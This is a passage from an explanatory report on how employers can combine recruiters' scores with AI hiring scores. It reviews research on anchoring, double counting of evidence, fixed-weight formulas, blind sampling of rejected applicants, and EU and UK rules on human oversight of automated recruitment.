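| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula would pick the better of two random applicants about 65% of the time and the experts about 59%. The other gaps are less certain, because the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit one sample too closely.

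In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that formulas predicted human health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In more than half, the two were about equally accurate or the experts did better. Employers still rarely use formulas (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020).

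Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of the experts' disadvantage to inconsistency. An expert may give an applicant's past achievements a lot of weight in one case and little in the next. Sometimes there is a good reason for the change, but it usually makes the prediction worse. In earlier research, a formula that copied an expert's own average weights predicted better than the expert did. These findings are a reason to avoid combining scores by intuition, but not to drop the recruiter's rubric scores, because experts are still good at gathering information and judging its parts.

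These studies mostly concern test results, interviews and records, not a recruiter's score and an AI's score. Shu reviews several older studies that are closer to that case, because experts saw a formula or its predictions and could depart from them.

| Task | Judges | Judges alone | Judges with the formula | Formula alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying brain impairment | 12 psychologists and students | 41% | 50% | 62% |
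| Detecting decline from brain damage | 5 psychologists | 58% | 75% | 83% |
| Telling murderers from property offenders | 6 students | 51% | 58% | 83% |

In each case the formula helped the judges, but they would have been right more often if they had just adopted its answer. The studies are tiny, and the formula didn't always help. Five interns who did the second task gained nothing from the formula, and neither did college counsellors who had to look up its predictions in a table. Eight football coaches tried to improve on a formula's forecasts of match results, using any other information they liked, but couldn't beat it.

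### Why people keep their first score

Free revision works poorly partly because people who have committed to a score tend to discount advice. They may anchor on that score, and they know their own reasons better than the AI's. Changing a recorded score also takes some work and may look like admitting a mistake.

If the recruiter and the AI are equally accurate, giving the AI less weight than the recruiter raises the variance only a little. With unrelated errors, a weight of 0.3 on the AI gives a variance of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for an equal average. With the better AI in the table above, the same weight gives about twice the lowest possible variance.

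How strongly people resist revising their answers varies with the setting. The veterinary radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues rarely revised theirs, while the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did so more readily.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people stay close to their first score even when the case against it is clear. At computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the writers' response and can then change their scores. They seldom do, and many researchers suspect that anchoring is the reason.

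The trial had 108 participants, all with a doctorate or working toward one. Each reviewed the same invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products. Half saw an animated chart in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23. After this second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page, and asked them to update their reviews. Because the fault appeared to be technical, they could not blame the paper's writers for the weak first chart.

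| | First score, frozen chart | Revised score | Score from those who saw the full chart at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw the full chart at once, so Liu and colleagues found no evidence of anchoring. Of the 54 people who could revise, 39 left their overall score unchanged, but this is compatible with the first result. Seeing the full chart changed the average overall score by only about half a point, and reviewers gave whole-number scores, so a minority of them could make up that difference. An employer therefore can't conclude that recruiters are stubborn just because few of them change their scores.

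The trial is weak evidence about the overall score. Scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had planned for. Based on the spread they report, the true gap between the revised scores and the other group's could be from about −0.4 to 0.7 points. That range includes the gap of about 0.5 that would have remained if nobody had revised. The result for the evidence-quality rating is more convincing, because reviewers revised that rating all the way to the other group's level, and it was the rating that the chart affected most directly.

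Even so, the corrected chart gave reviewers a new fact that they had an innocent excuse for missing, whereas an AI score is another opinion about facts the recruiter has already seen. The reviewers also had no audience, and Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may defend their first position more when colleagues can see it. The trial gives some reason to think that recruiters would revise readily if the software pointed them to a line in the CV they had overlooked.

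### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also give too much weight to an AI's prediction because they don't realise how much of the information in it they already have. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found both this error and discounting in a study of 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that each patient had certain conditions. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

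The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions cut the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The AI had never seen that history, so the radiologists could contribute information it lacked.

The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how 68 of the radiologists revised their estimates for cases they read both with and without the AI. The model uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities in which separate pieces of evidence can be added together:

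revised log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

A radiologist who combined their own reading and the AI's evidence perfectly would give each a weight of 1, provided that the AI's evidence included only what it added to that reading. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26, which was too low. This figure isn't comparable with the weight of advice. The model also fitted best on the assumption that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence from their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

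Ignoring this overlap can lead a person to adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose an AI gives the typical applicant a 50% chance of doing a job well. A recruiter reads an impressive CV and puts the chance at 85%. The AI gives this applicant 65%. That is above average, so the recruiter takes it as confirmation and becomes more confident. But the AI usually gives about 80% to applicants with CVs this impressive, so its 65% is evidence against this applicant, and the recruiter should become less confident.

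Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, the AI's prediction pointed one way on its own and the other way when considered alongside the radiologist's own reading. In these cases, seeing the prediction increased the radiologists' error. It reduced their error in another quarter of readings, where they adjusted their assessments in the right direction without overshooting. In the remaining half it increased their error slightly, and overall the gains and losses cancelled out.

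A simple formula did better with the same information. Agarwal and colleagues used fixed weights to combine the AI's prediction with the estimate each radiologist had made without it. They measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher score than a patient without it. This was 0.88 for the formula and 0.85 for the AI alone. The researchers chose the weights using the same cases, so 0.88 may be slightly too high. Still, the formula needed the radiologists' independent estimates, which is a good reason to collect a reviewer's score before showing the AI's, even if the reviewer never revises it.

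Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out mathematically when this double counting outweighs the AI's help. The answer depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

- When overlap is low, seeing the AI's output helps even people who ignore the overlap.
- When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a strong one improves them.
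- When it is high, they should never see the output. The better choice is the person alone or, once the AI is good enough, the AI alone.

The model assumes that people completely ignore the overlap between their information and the AI's, so real recruiters may do better than it predicts. It suggests that recruiters who read the same CV as the AI are poorly placed to decide for themselves how much weight to give its score, and that an interviewer who has spent an hour with the applicant is better placed.

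For radiology, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI should decide some cases and radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its predictions. RSNA (2025), a radiology society, reports that Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar also called for separate roles in an editorial. Rajpurkar also worked on Agarwal's study, so the editorial is not independent support. An employer that copied this approach would have the AI reject some applicants with no human review, which defeats the purpose of having a recruiter read the applications.

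### Three rules for the final decision

Under free revision, the recruiter sees the AI's score and enters any final score they like. This lets the recruiter correct an obvious AI mistake, such as an overlooked licence. But it leaves room for discounting and double counting, and two recruiters with the same pair of scores may reach different decisions.

**Fixed weights.** The employer combines the two locked scores with a formula chosen in advance. It first puts them on a common scale, usually by subtracting the average score for the batch and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Suppose the recruiter's totals average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the AI's average 62 with a standard deviation of 12. An applicant with 3.8 from the recruiter and 56 from the AI has standardised scores of +1 and −0.5. With equal weights, the combined score is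 +0.25.

If H is the recruiter's error variance, A is the AI's, and C is the covariance of their errors (r × √(H × A)), the best weight on the AI is

(H − C) / (H + A − 2C)

If the recruiter's errors have a variance of 3 and the AI's have a variance of 1, the AI score's weight is 0.75 when the errors are unrelated. If the errors correlate at 0.5, that weight rises to 0.94, and the combined score has an error variance of 0.99, compared with 1 for the AI alone. The recruiter's score then adds almost nothing, so an employer should check how strongly the errors correlate before paying for two judgements on every application.

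Most employers won't know these variances. Equal weights are a sensible default because they do tolerably well over a wide range of variances. In the example with unrelated errors, equal weights give a variance of 1.00, which is worse than the ideal 0.75 but still far better than the recruiter's 3.

Recruiters can also game a formula. If a recruiter wants an applicant's combined score to be 70 and knows that the AI usually gives similar applicants 80, they can enter 60. Agarwal and colleagues mention this kind of strategic response as a question for future research. Locking the recruiter's score before the AI's appears makes gaming harder, but a recruiter who has learned how the AI usually scores applicants can still do it.

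**A second review of large disagreements.** The employer uses the formula for most applications and sends those with a large gap between the human and AI scores to another reviewer. If the two standardised scores have a correlation of r, the gap between them has a variance of 2 − 2r. At r = 0.5 the variance is 1, so the standard deviation is also 1. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 13% are larger than 1.5 in either direction. That is 27 of the 200 applications, or about 80 minutes of extra reading at three minutes each. Here r is the correlation between the scores themselves, so it reflects real differences between applicants as well as shared mistakes.

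| Correlation between the scores | Gap above 1 | Gap above 1.5 | Gap above 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 86 | 47 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 27 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |

The table shows how many of 200 applications would go to a second reviewer at each threshold. No published study appears to have tested which threshold works best in hiring, so an employer may have to start from the number of second reviews it can handle.

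This rule requires the first score to be independent. If the recruiter had seen the AI's scores first and moved their own scores halfway toward them, every gap would be half as large. With a correlation of 0.5 between the original scores, a threshold of 1.5 would then flag, on average, fewer than one application in the pile. The employer might take this to mean that the recruiter and the AI agree.

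A large gap between the two scores is also weaker evidence than it seems that their average is wrong. Suppose the recruiter and the AI are equally accurate and their errors follow a bell curve. If their scores are 40 points apart, most likely one is about 20 points too high and the other about 20 points too low. Averaging cancels these errors, so the average is as accurate as it would be after a small disagreement. Under these assumptions, the employer would gain as much from sending 27 random applications to a second reviewer as from sending the 27 with large gaps.

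A second review is useful when the two scores are far apart because one of them may be the result of a blunder. The recruiter may miss the second page of a CV, or the software may fail to read a file. If the other score is roughly right, averaging the two keeps half of the error, whereas a second reviewer can find the cause and discard the bad score. To check whether blunders are common enough to justify this step, an employer can have someone look for them in a few dozen old applications with large gaps between the scores and the same number with small gaps.

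Some large gaps also make no difference to who gets an interview, because both scores are too low. With ten interview places and a correlation of 0.5, the recruiter's top ten and the AI's top ten would have only two or three applicants in common. About 15 others would be in only one of the two lists. If the employer can do only a few second reviews, these 15 are a better place to start than the 27 applicants with the largest gaps.

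## Keeping the judgements independent in daily use

Fixed weights and second reviews work as intended only if the AI has not influenced the recruiter's first score. Software can hide the AI's score until the recruiter has locked their own, but the recruiter can still learn the AI's assessment of an applicant in other ways, often before anyone opens the scoring form.

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI at work. Most felt fully in charge of hiring. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one. Yet AI had often written the job descriptions, interview questions and rubrics they relied on, filtered the applications and summarised the interviews. One recruiter could "almost blindly" interview the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because a human remained responsible. The researchers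 chose people who already used generative AI, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are. But they suggest that recruiters' own accounts are a poor measure of whether they judge independently.

### Applicants the AI has already removed

Recruiters can't score applications they never receive. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that there was no need to double-check whom the AI filter had removed, because its output was trustworthy. If an AI removes 240 of 300 applicants, scoring the other 60 independently doesn't check whether those 240 should have been removed.

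The surest way to prevent this is to have people score every applicant. Where that takes too long, the software can mix a random selection of the applications it filtered out into the recruiter's queue, unmarked. Surati and colleagues describe the problem but didn't test a remedy. A filter for a required licence is less of a concern because its decisions are easy to check.

### File order and AI-written summaries

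Random file order hides the ranking only if the software shuffles all the files together. If the files arrive in two batches, with the AI's top-ranked files in the first, the batches still reveal which files the AI ranked higher. Dror and Wertheim's experiments with shuffled lists don't show how well shuffling works in hiring, because their fingerprint examiners probably still expected the best candidate prints at the top.

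An AI-written summary can convey a verdict without a number. A recruiter who reads "Impressive leader with a strong delivery record" learns about as much as from a 4 out of 5. A neutrally worded summary can also convey a verdict if it lists three achievements and leaves out a two-year gap. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcript.

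Recruiters should therefore read the original CV before giving their first score, and see the summary only when the AI's score is shown. If that takes too long, a tool could copy dates, job titles and qualifications into the same layout for every applicant, with a link to the original and no adjectives. The closest evidence comes from Lane and colleagues, who found that screeners followed AI recommendations more often when the recommendations came with written reasons. The researchers didn't test hiding a summary until after the first score.

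### Colleagues and chatbots

Recruiters can also be influenced by the AI's ranking through a colleague who has seen it. The remedy is to lock everyone's scores before anyone discusses the applicants, and to hide comments as well as scores. The physics instructors who marked exam answers without conferring show that this is workable, but their study had no comparison group of instructors who conferred.

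A recruiter's own use of a chatbot is harder to control. One recruiter in the interviews asked ChatGPT how closely each CV matched the job description, as a percentage, and called the answer "a helpful tip". An employer's records would show that recruiter's first score as independent. If the chatbot and the employer's model make similar mistakes, the recruiter's agreement with the model would look like confirmation. A chatbot that has seen the recruiter's opinion may also just repeat that opinion.

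Banning chatbots is difficult because recruiters can use them on their phones. The employer could instead provide an assistant that explains unfamiliar qualifications and technologies but doesn't rate candidates until the recruiter has locked a score. Some of the demand is for this kind of help. Another recruiter, for example, used AI to put technical job descriptions into plain language. Surati and colleagues did not test a ban or a restricted assistant.

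### Placeholder scores

A recruiter in a hurry can give every applicant a 3, reveal the AI's scores and copy them. To discourage this, the employer can require a line from the CV as evidence for each score, and reveal the AI's scores only after the recruiter has scored a whole batch, so that entering a quick 3 doesn't immediately reveal the AI's score.

Extra work can distort scores if it applies to only some of them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they flagged than when they only had to flag it. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. If recruiters have to provide evidence only for high or low scores, they may learn that a middle score of 3 takes less work, so the same requirement should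 apply to every score.

Beck and colleagues also found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographics did. Sceptics caught more errors, while people who favoured automation relied on the AI too much. Hiding the AI's output should reduce this difference between reviewers, at least in their first scores.

Time spent on a file is only a rough sign of effort. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, some workers spent about 10% longer on their first answers than others but were no more accurate. A better check is to give two recruiters some of the same applications and compare their first scores. If one recruiter's scores are unrelated to the other's, the employer should review what that recruiter is recording as evidence.

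### Would recruiters choose not to look?

An employer could let recruiters decide whether to hide the AI's score. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) studied a similar choice about other information in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*. They gave 798 people with hiring experience a checklist of details about applicants for an imaginary vacancy. Five items, such as skills and work experience, were meant to be useful. The other two, either race and gender or name and photograph, could bias a decision.

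Some participants ticked the details they wanted to see, and others ticked the details they didn't want to see. Some chose for themselves, and others chose for someone else who would do the screening.

| Comparison | Chose to see the potentially biasing details |
| --- | --- |
| Had to ask for details | 22.3% |
| Had to decline details | 32.1% |
| Choosing for someone else | 21.4% |
| Choosing for themselves | 32.9% |
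| Race and gender | 17.0% |
| Name and photograph | 37.3% |

People were more willing to restrict someone else's information than their own, perhaps because they considered themselves less prone to bias. They were also more likely to ask for a name than for someone's race, although a name can reveal race. The study measured only what people chose to see, so it can't show whether seeing less would have improved their decisions.

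Fath and colleagues didn't offer participants an AI score, but about 91% asked to see the useful details, and recruiters would probably regard an AI score as useful too. Voluntary blinding is therefore likely to work less well for an AI ranking than for race or gender. Hiding the score by default should help, but more than a fifth of participants chose to see potentially biasing details even when they had to ask for them, so it is safer for someone else to lock access to the score before the hiring round begins.

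Many employers are also unfamiliar with blinding of any kind. Fath and colleagues had earlier surveyed more than 800 human resources professionals and found that 81% had never worked anywhere that used blinding in hiring.

### The cost in hours

Scoring an application on a rubric, with evidence, takes longer than skimming it. If each application takes six minutes, two reviewers who both score all 300 applicants need 60 hours in total. If they both score the same random 10%, they need 6 hours. An employer can also choose a percentage in between.

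| Applications scored without seeing the AI's output | Reviewers per application | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 300 | 2 | 60 |
| All 300 | 1 | 30 |
| The AI's top 60 and a random 24 of the rest | 2 | 16.8 |
| A random 30 | 2 | 6 |

These figures leave out the time reviewers need to look at the AI's scores and enter their final scores. At one minute for each application a reviewer scores, that adds 10 hours to the first option.

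The option that takes the least work checks the AI but doesn't replace scoring applicants before seeing its ranking. The other 270 applicants still go through the employer's normal process. For the third option, the software should mix the 24 applicants the AI rejected with the 60 others, so that reviewers don't know which ones it rejected when they score them.

### What a blind random sample can reveal

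If the AI shortlists 60 of the 300 applicants, a random sample of 30 will contain about 6 people it shortlisted and 24 it rejected. The reviewers score all 30 without knowing whom the AI shortlisted. The software has to choose the sample at random, because a manager who picks rejected files that look interesting will find more mistakes than is typical.

Suppose the reviewers would have interviewed 3 of the 24 rejected applicants. That is 12.5%, which suggests there are about 30 such people among the 240 the AI rejected. But the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 75. Even finding none wouldn't rule out such rejections. If 25 of the 240 deserved an interview, a random 24 would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

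The employer can get a more precise figure by combining several rounds that used the same model for similar jobs. After ten rounds, the sample would contain about 240 rejected applicants. If the reviewers would have interviewed 12.5% of them, the plausible range would be about 9% to 17%. A sample of 30 is also much too small to detect discrimination, because if one applicant in ten is over 55, the sample will contain only about three applicants of that age.

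The reviewers make mistakes too. Even if none of the 24 rejected applicants is suitable, a reviewer who wrongly passes one unsuitable person in ten will pass two or three of them. Counting only applicants whom both reviewers pass would cut this to about one applicant in every four samples if the reviewers' errors are unrelated, but in practice both may overrate the same polished CV. The sample therefore measures how often careful reviewers disagree with the AI, and the reviewers may sometimes be wrong. It also can't reveal mistakes that the reviewers and the AI share, such as ignoring good experience that the rubric leaves out.

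A blind sample can also show how much the ranking influences recruiters, if the software randomly selects which applications each recruiter scores blind. If recruiters' decisions match the AI's on 70% of the blind applications and 85% of the others, seeing the ranking probably accounts for the 15-point difference, though this doesn't show whether the ranking improved their decisions. With only 30 blind applications, the 70% has a standard error of about 8 points, so this comparison also needs several rounds.

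Finally, reviewing a sample corrects only the mistakes in that sample. If the AI wrongly rejected 30 people, about 27 of them will be outside a 10% sample. The employer can help them only by reviewing the remaining rejected applications.

### Interviewers who don't know how a candidate was chosen

To find out whether the reviewers or the AI were right, an employer needs evidence beyond the CV, gathered by someone who doesn't know what the AI recommended. The larger field experiment in *Better Together* used final interviews for this. About 37,000 people applied for a junior developer job advertised by micro1, a company that sells an AI interviewer. The researchers randomly assigned 70% of the applicants to an AI interview and 30% to résumé screening, and recruiters then chose 35 finalists from each group. People other than the recruiters interviewed the finalists without knowing which group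 they came from.

Nineteen of the 35 finalists from the AI group passed (54%), compared with 12 of the 35 from the résumé group (34%). The interviewers' opinions of AI can't easily explain this gap, because they didn't know which finalists it had helped select. An employer can easily withhold the same information by leaving the AI's score and report out of the interviewer's file.

The 20-point gap is imprecise because there were only 70 finalists. Its standard error is 12 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from about −3 to 43 points. The published table marks the gap as significant at the 5% level, but these figures imply a p-value of about 0.09. Adjusting for the finalists' other characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points, which is significant.

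The experiment also didn't compare AI with unaided recruiters, because recruiters in the résumé group saw an algorithm's score from 0 to 100 for each application. The AI group began with more than twice as many applicants, which may have made it easier to find 35 good ones, although only about a quarter completed the AI interview. Two of the four researchers had positions at micro1.

Nobody who failed the AI interview reached the final stage, so the blind interviews couldn't show whether the AI had rejected good people. When the researchers checked LinkedIn profiles five months later, applicants who had passed the AI interview were about as likely to have found a new job as those who had completed it but failed. That is a crude measure of suitability for this job, but it gives no reassurance about the rejections. An employer that copied the design could also give final interviews to a few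 randomly chosen applicants whom the AI had rejected, again without telling the interviewers who had passed or failed.

### When managers can see who follows the AI

A score-first system records how often each recruiter changes a score after seeing the AI's score. A manager might use that record in performance reviews, but recruiters who know this may behave differently. *Barriers to AI Adoption* tested this effect with 450 freelance workers, who sorted images and could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendations. A human resources specialist then rated the workers, and the ratings helped decide who got another job at double the pay.

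The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy. Some workers knew that the specialist would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's. These workers switched to the AI's answer 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for workers whose switching was private. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They were no better at choosing which recommendations to follow, so by switching less often they missed some good advice.

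Workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. At the end of the job, they chose a trait for the employer to praise on their public profile. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the profile would also mention how much they had used the AI. Their worry had some basis, because when returning workers rated other workers in a second job, they marked them down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer. They did so even though the raters' own pay depended on the accuracy of the worker they were paired with.

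All the workers knew the specialist had been told to judge expected accuracy, but those whose switching was visible still switched less. Assuring the specialist that the workers had good track records didn't help either. So a manager's promise to ignore recruiters' switching rates may not be enough. It is safer to keep individual rates away from anyone who decides pay or promotion, and to give managers only accuracy figures and combined results. Workers whose switching was private had this kind of protection, so the experiment supports it, at least for sorting images.

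Pressure to follow the AI could be just as harmful. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that using AI more would be a corporate goal the following year. If an employer treats every disagreement with the AI as an error, recruiters may start to copy the AI, although the experiment didn't test this. The best switching rate varies between recruiters because it depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree.

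### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's current text on human oversight, requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stay aware of automation bias.

Article 14 doesn't specify whether people should judge before or after seeing the output. Its strictest rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and requires at least two people to separately verify a match that the system has already made.

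The oversight rules for recruitment tools don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

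The Act divides responsibility between suppliers and employers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that only suppliers have an explicit duty concerning automation bias, while employers control many of its causes, such as workload. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty should include making those people aware of automation bias. They also worry that suppliers will try to meet their own duty just by displaying a notice. A notice might achieve little, since the warnings Kupfer and colleagues tested did not clearly improve people's choices.

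Automation bias is also hard to prove from a single decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records such as the time spent on each decision. Locked first scores would be better evidence, because experts could see how far each recruiter moved toward the AI's ranking over hundreds of applications.

One exception in the Act assumes that a human judges first. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a system may be exempt from the high-risk rules if, among other conditions, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But this condition only helps define which systems are exempt, and doesn't require a human to judge first.

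Separately, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions about people. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final decision rested decisively on an automated score, even though a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an employer could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. If a recruiter carefully scores only the AI's top 60 applicants, that may therefore not change the legal status of the rejections of the other 240.

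British employers have had more freedom to make automated decisions since 5 February 2026, provided they offer safeguards and a right to challenge those decisions, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Human involvement still determines whether the safeguards apply. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) says the regulator considers whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

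Human involvement can be meaningful for one applicant but not for another applying for the same job. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first candidate has had meaningful human involvement. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in recruitment.

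Neither the AI Act, the GDPR nor the British test requires recruiters to score candidates before seeing the AI's ranking. A recruiter could meet the British test with the ranking on the screen, given enough time, skill and authority to depart from it. A recruiter who scores first could still fail the test if, for example, a formula gives the AI's score a weight of 0.94 and nobody can change the result, because the recruiter's score will then rarely affect who gets an interview.
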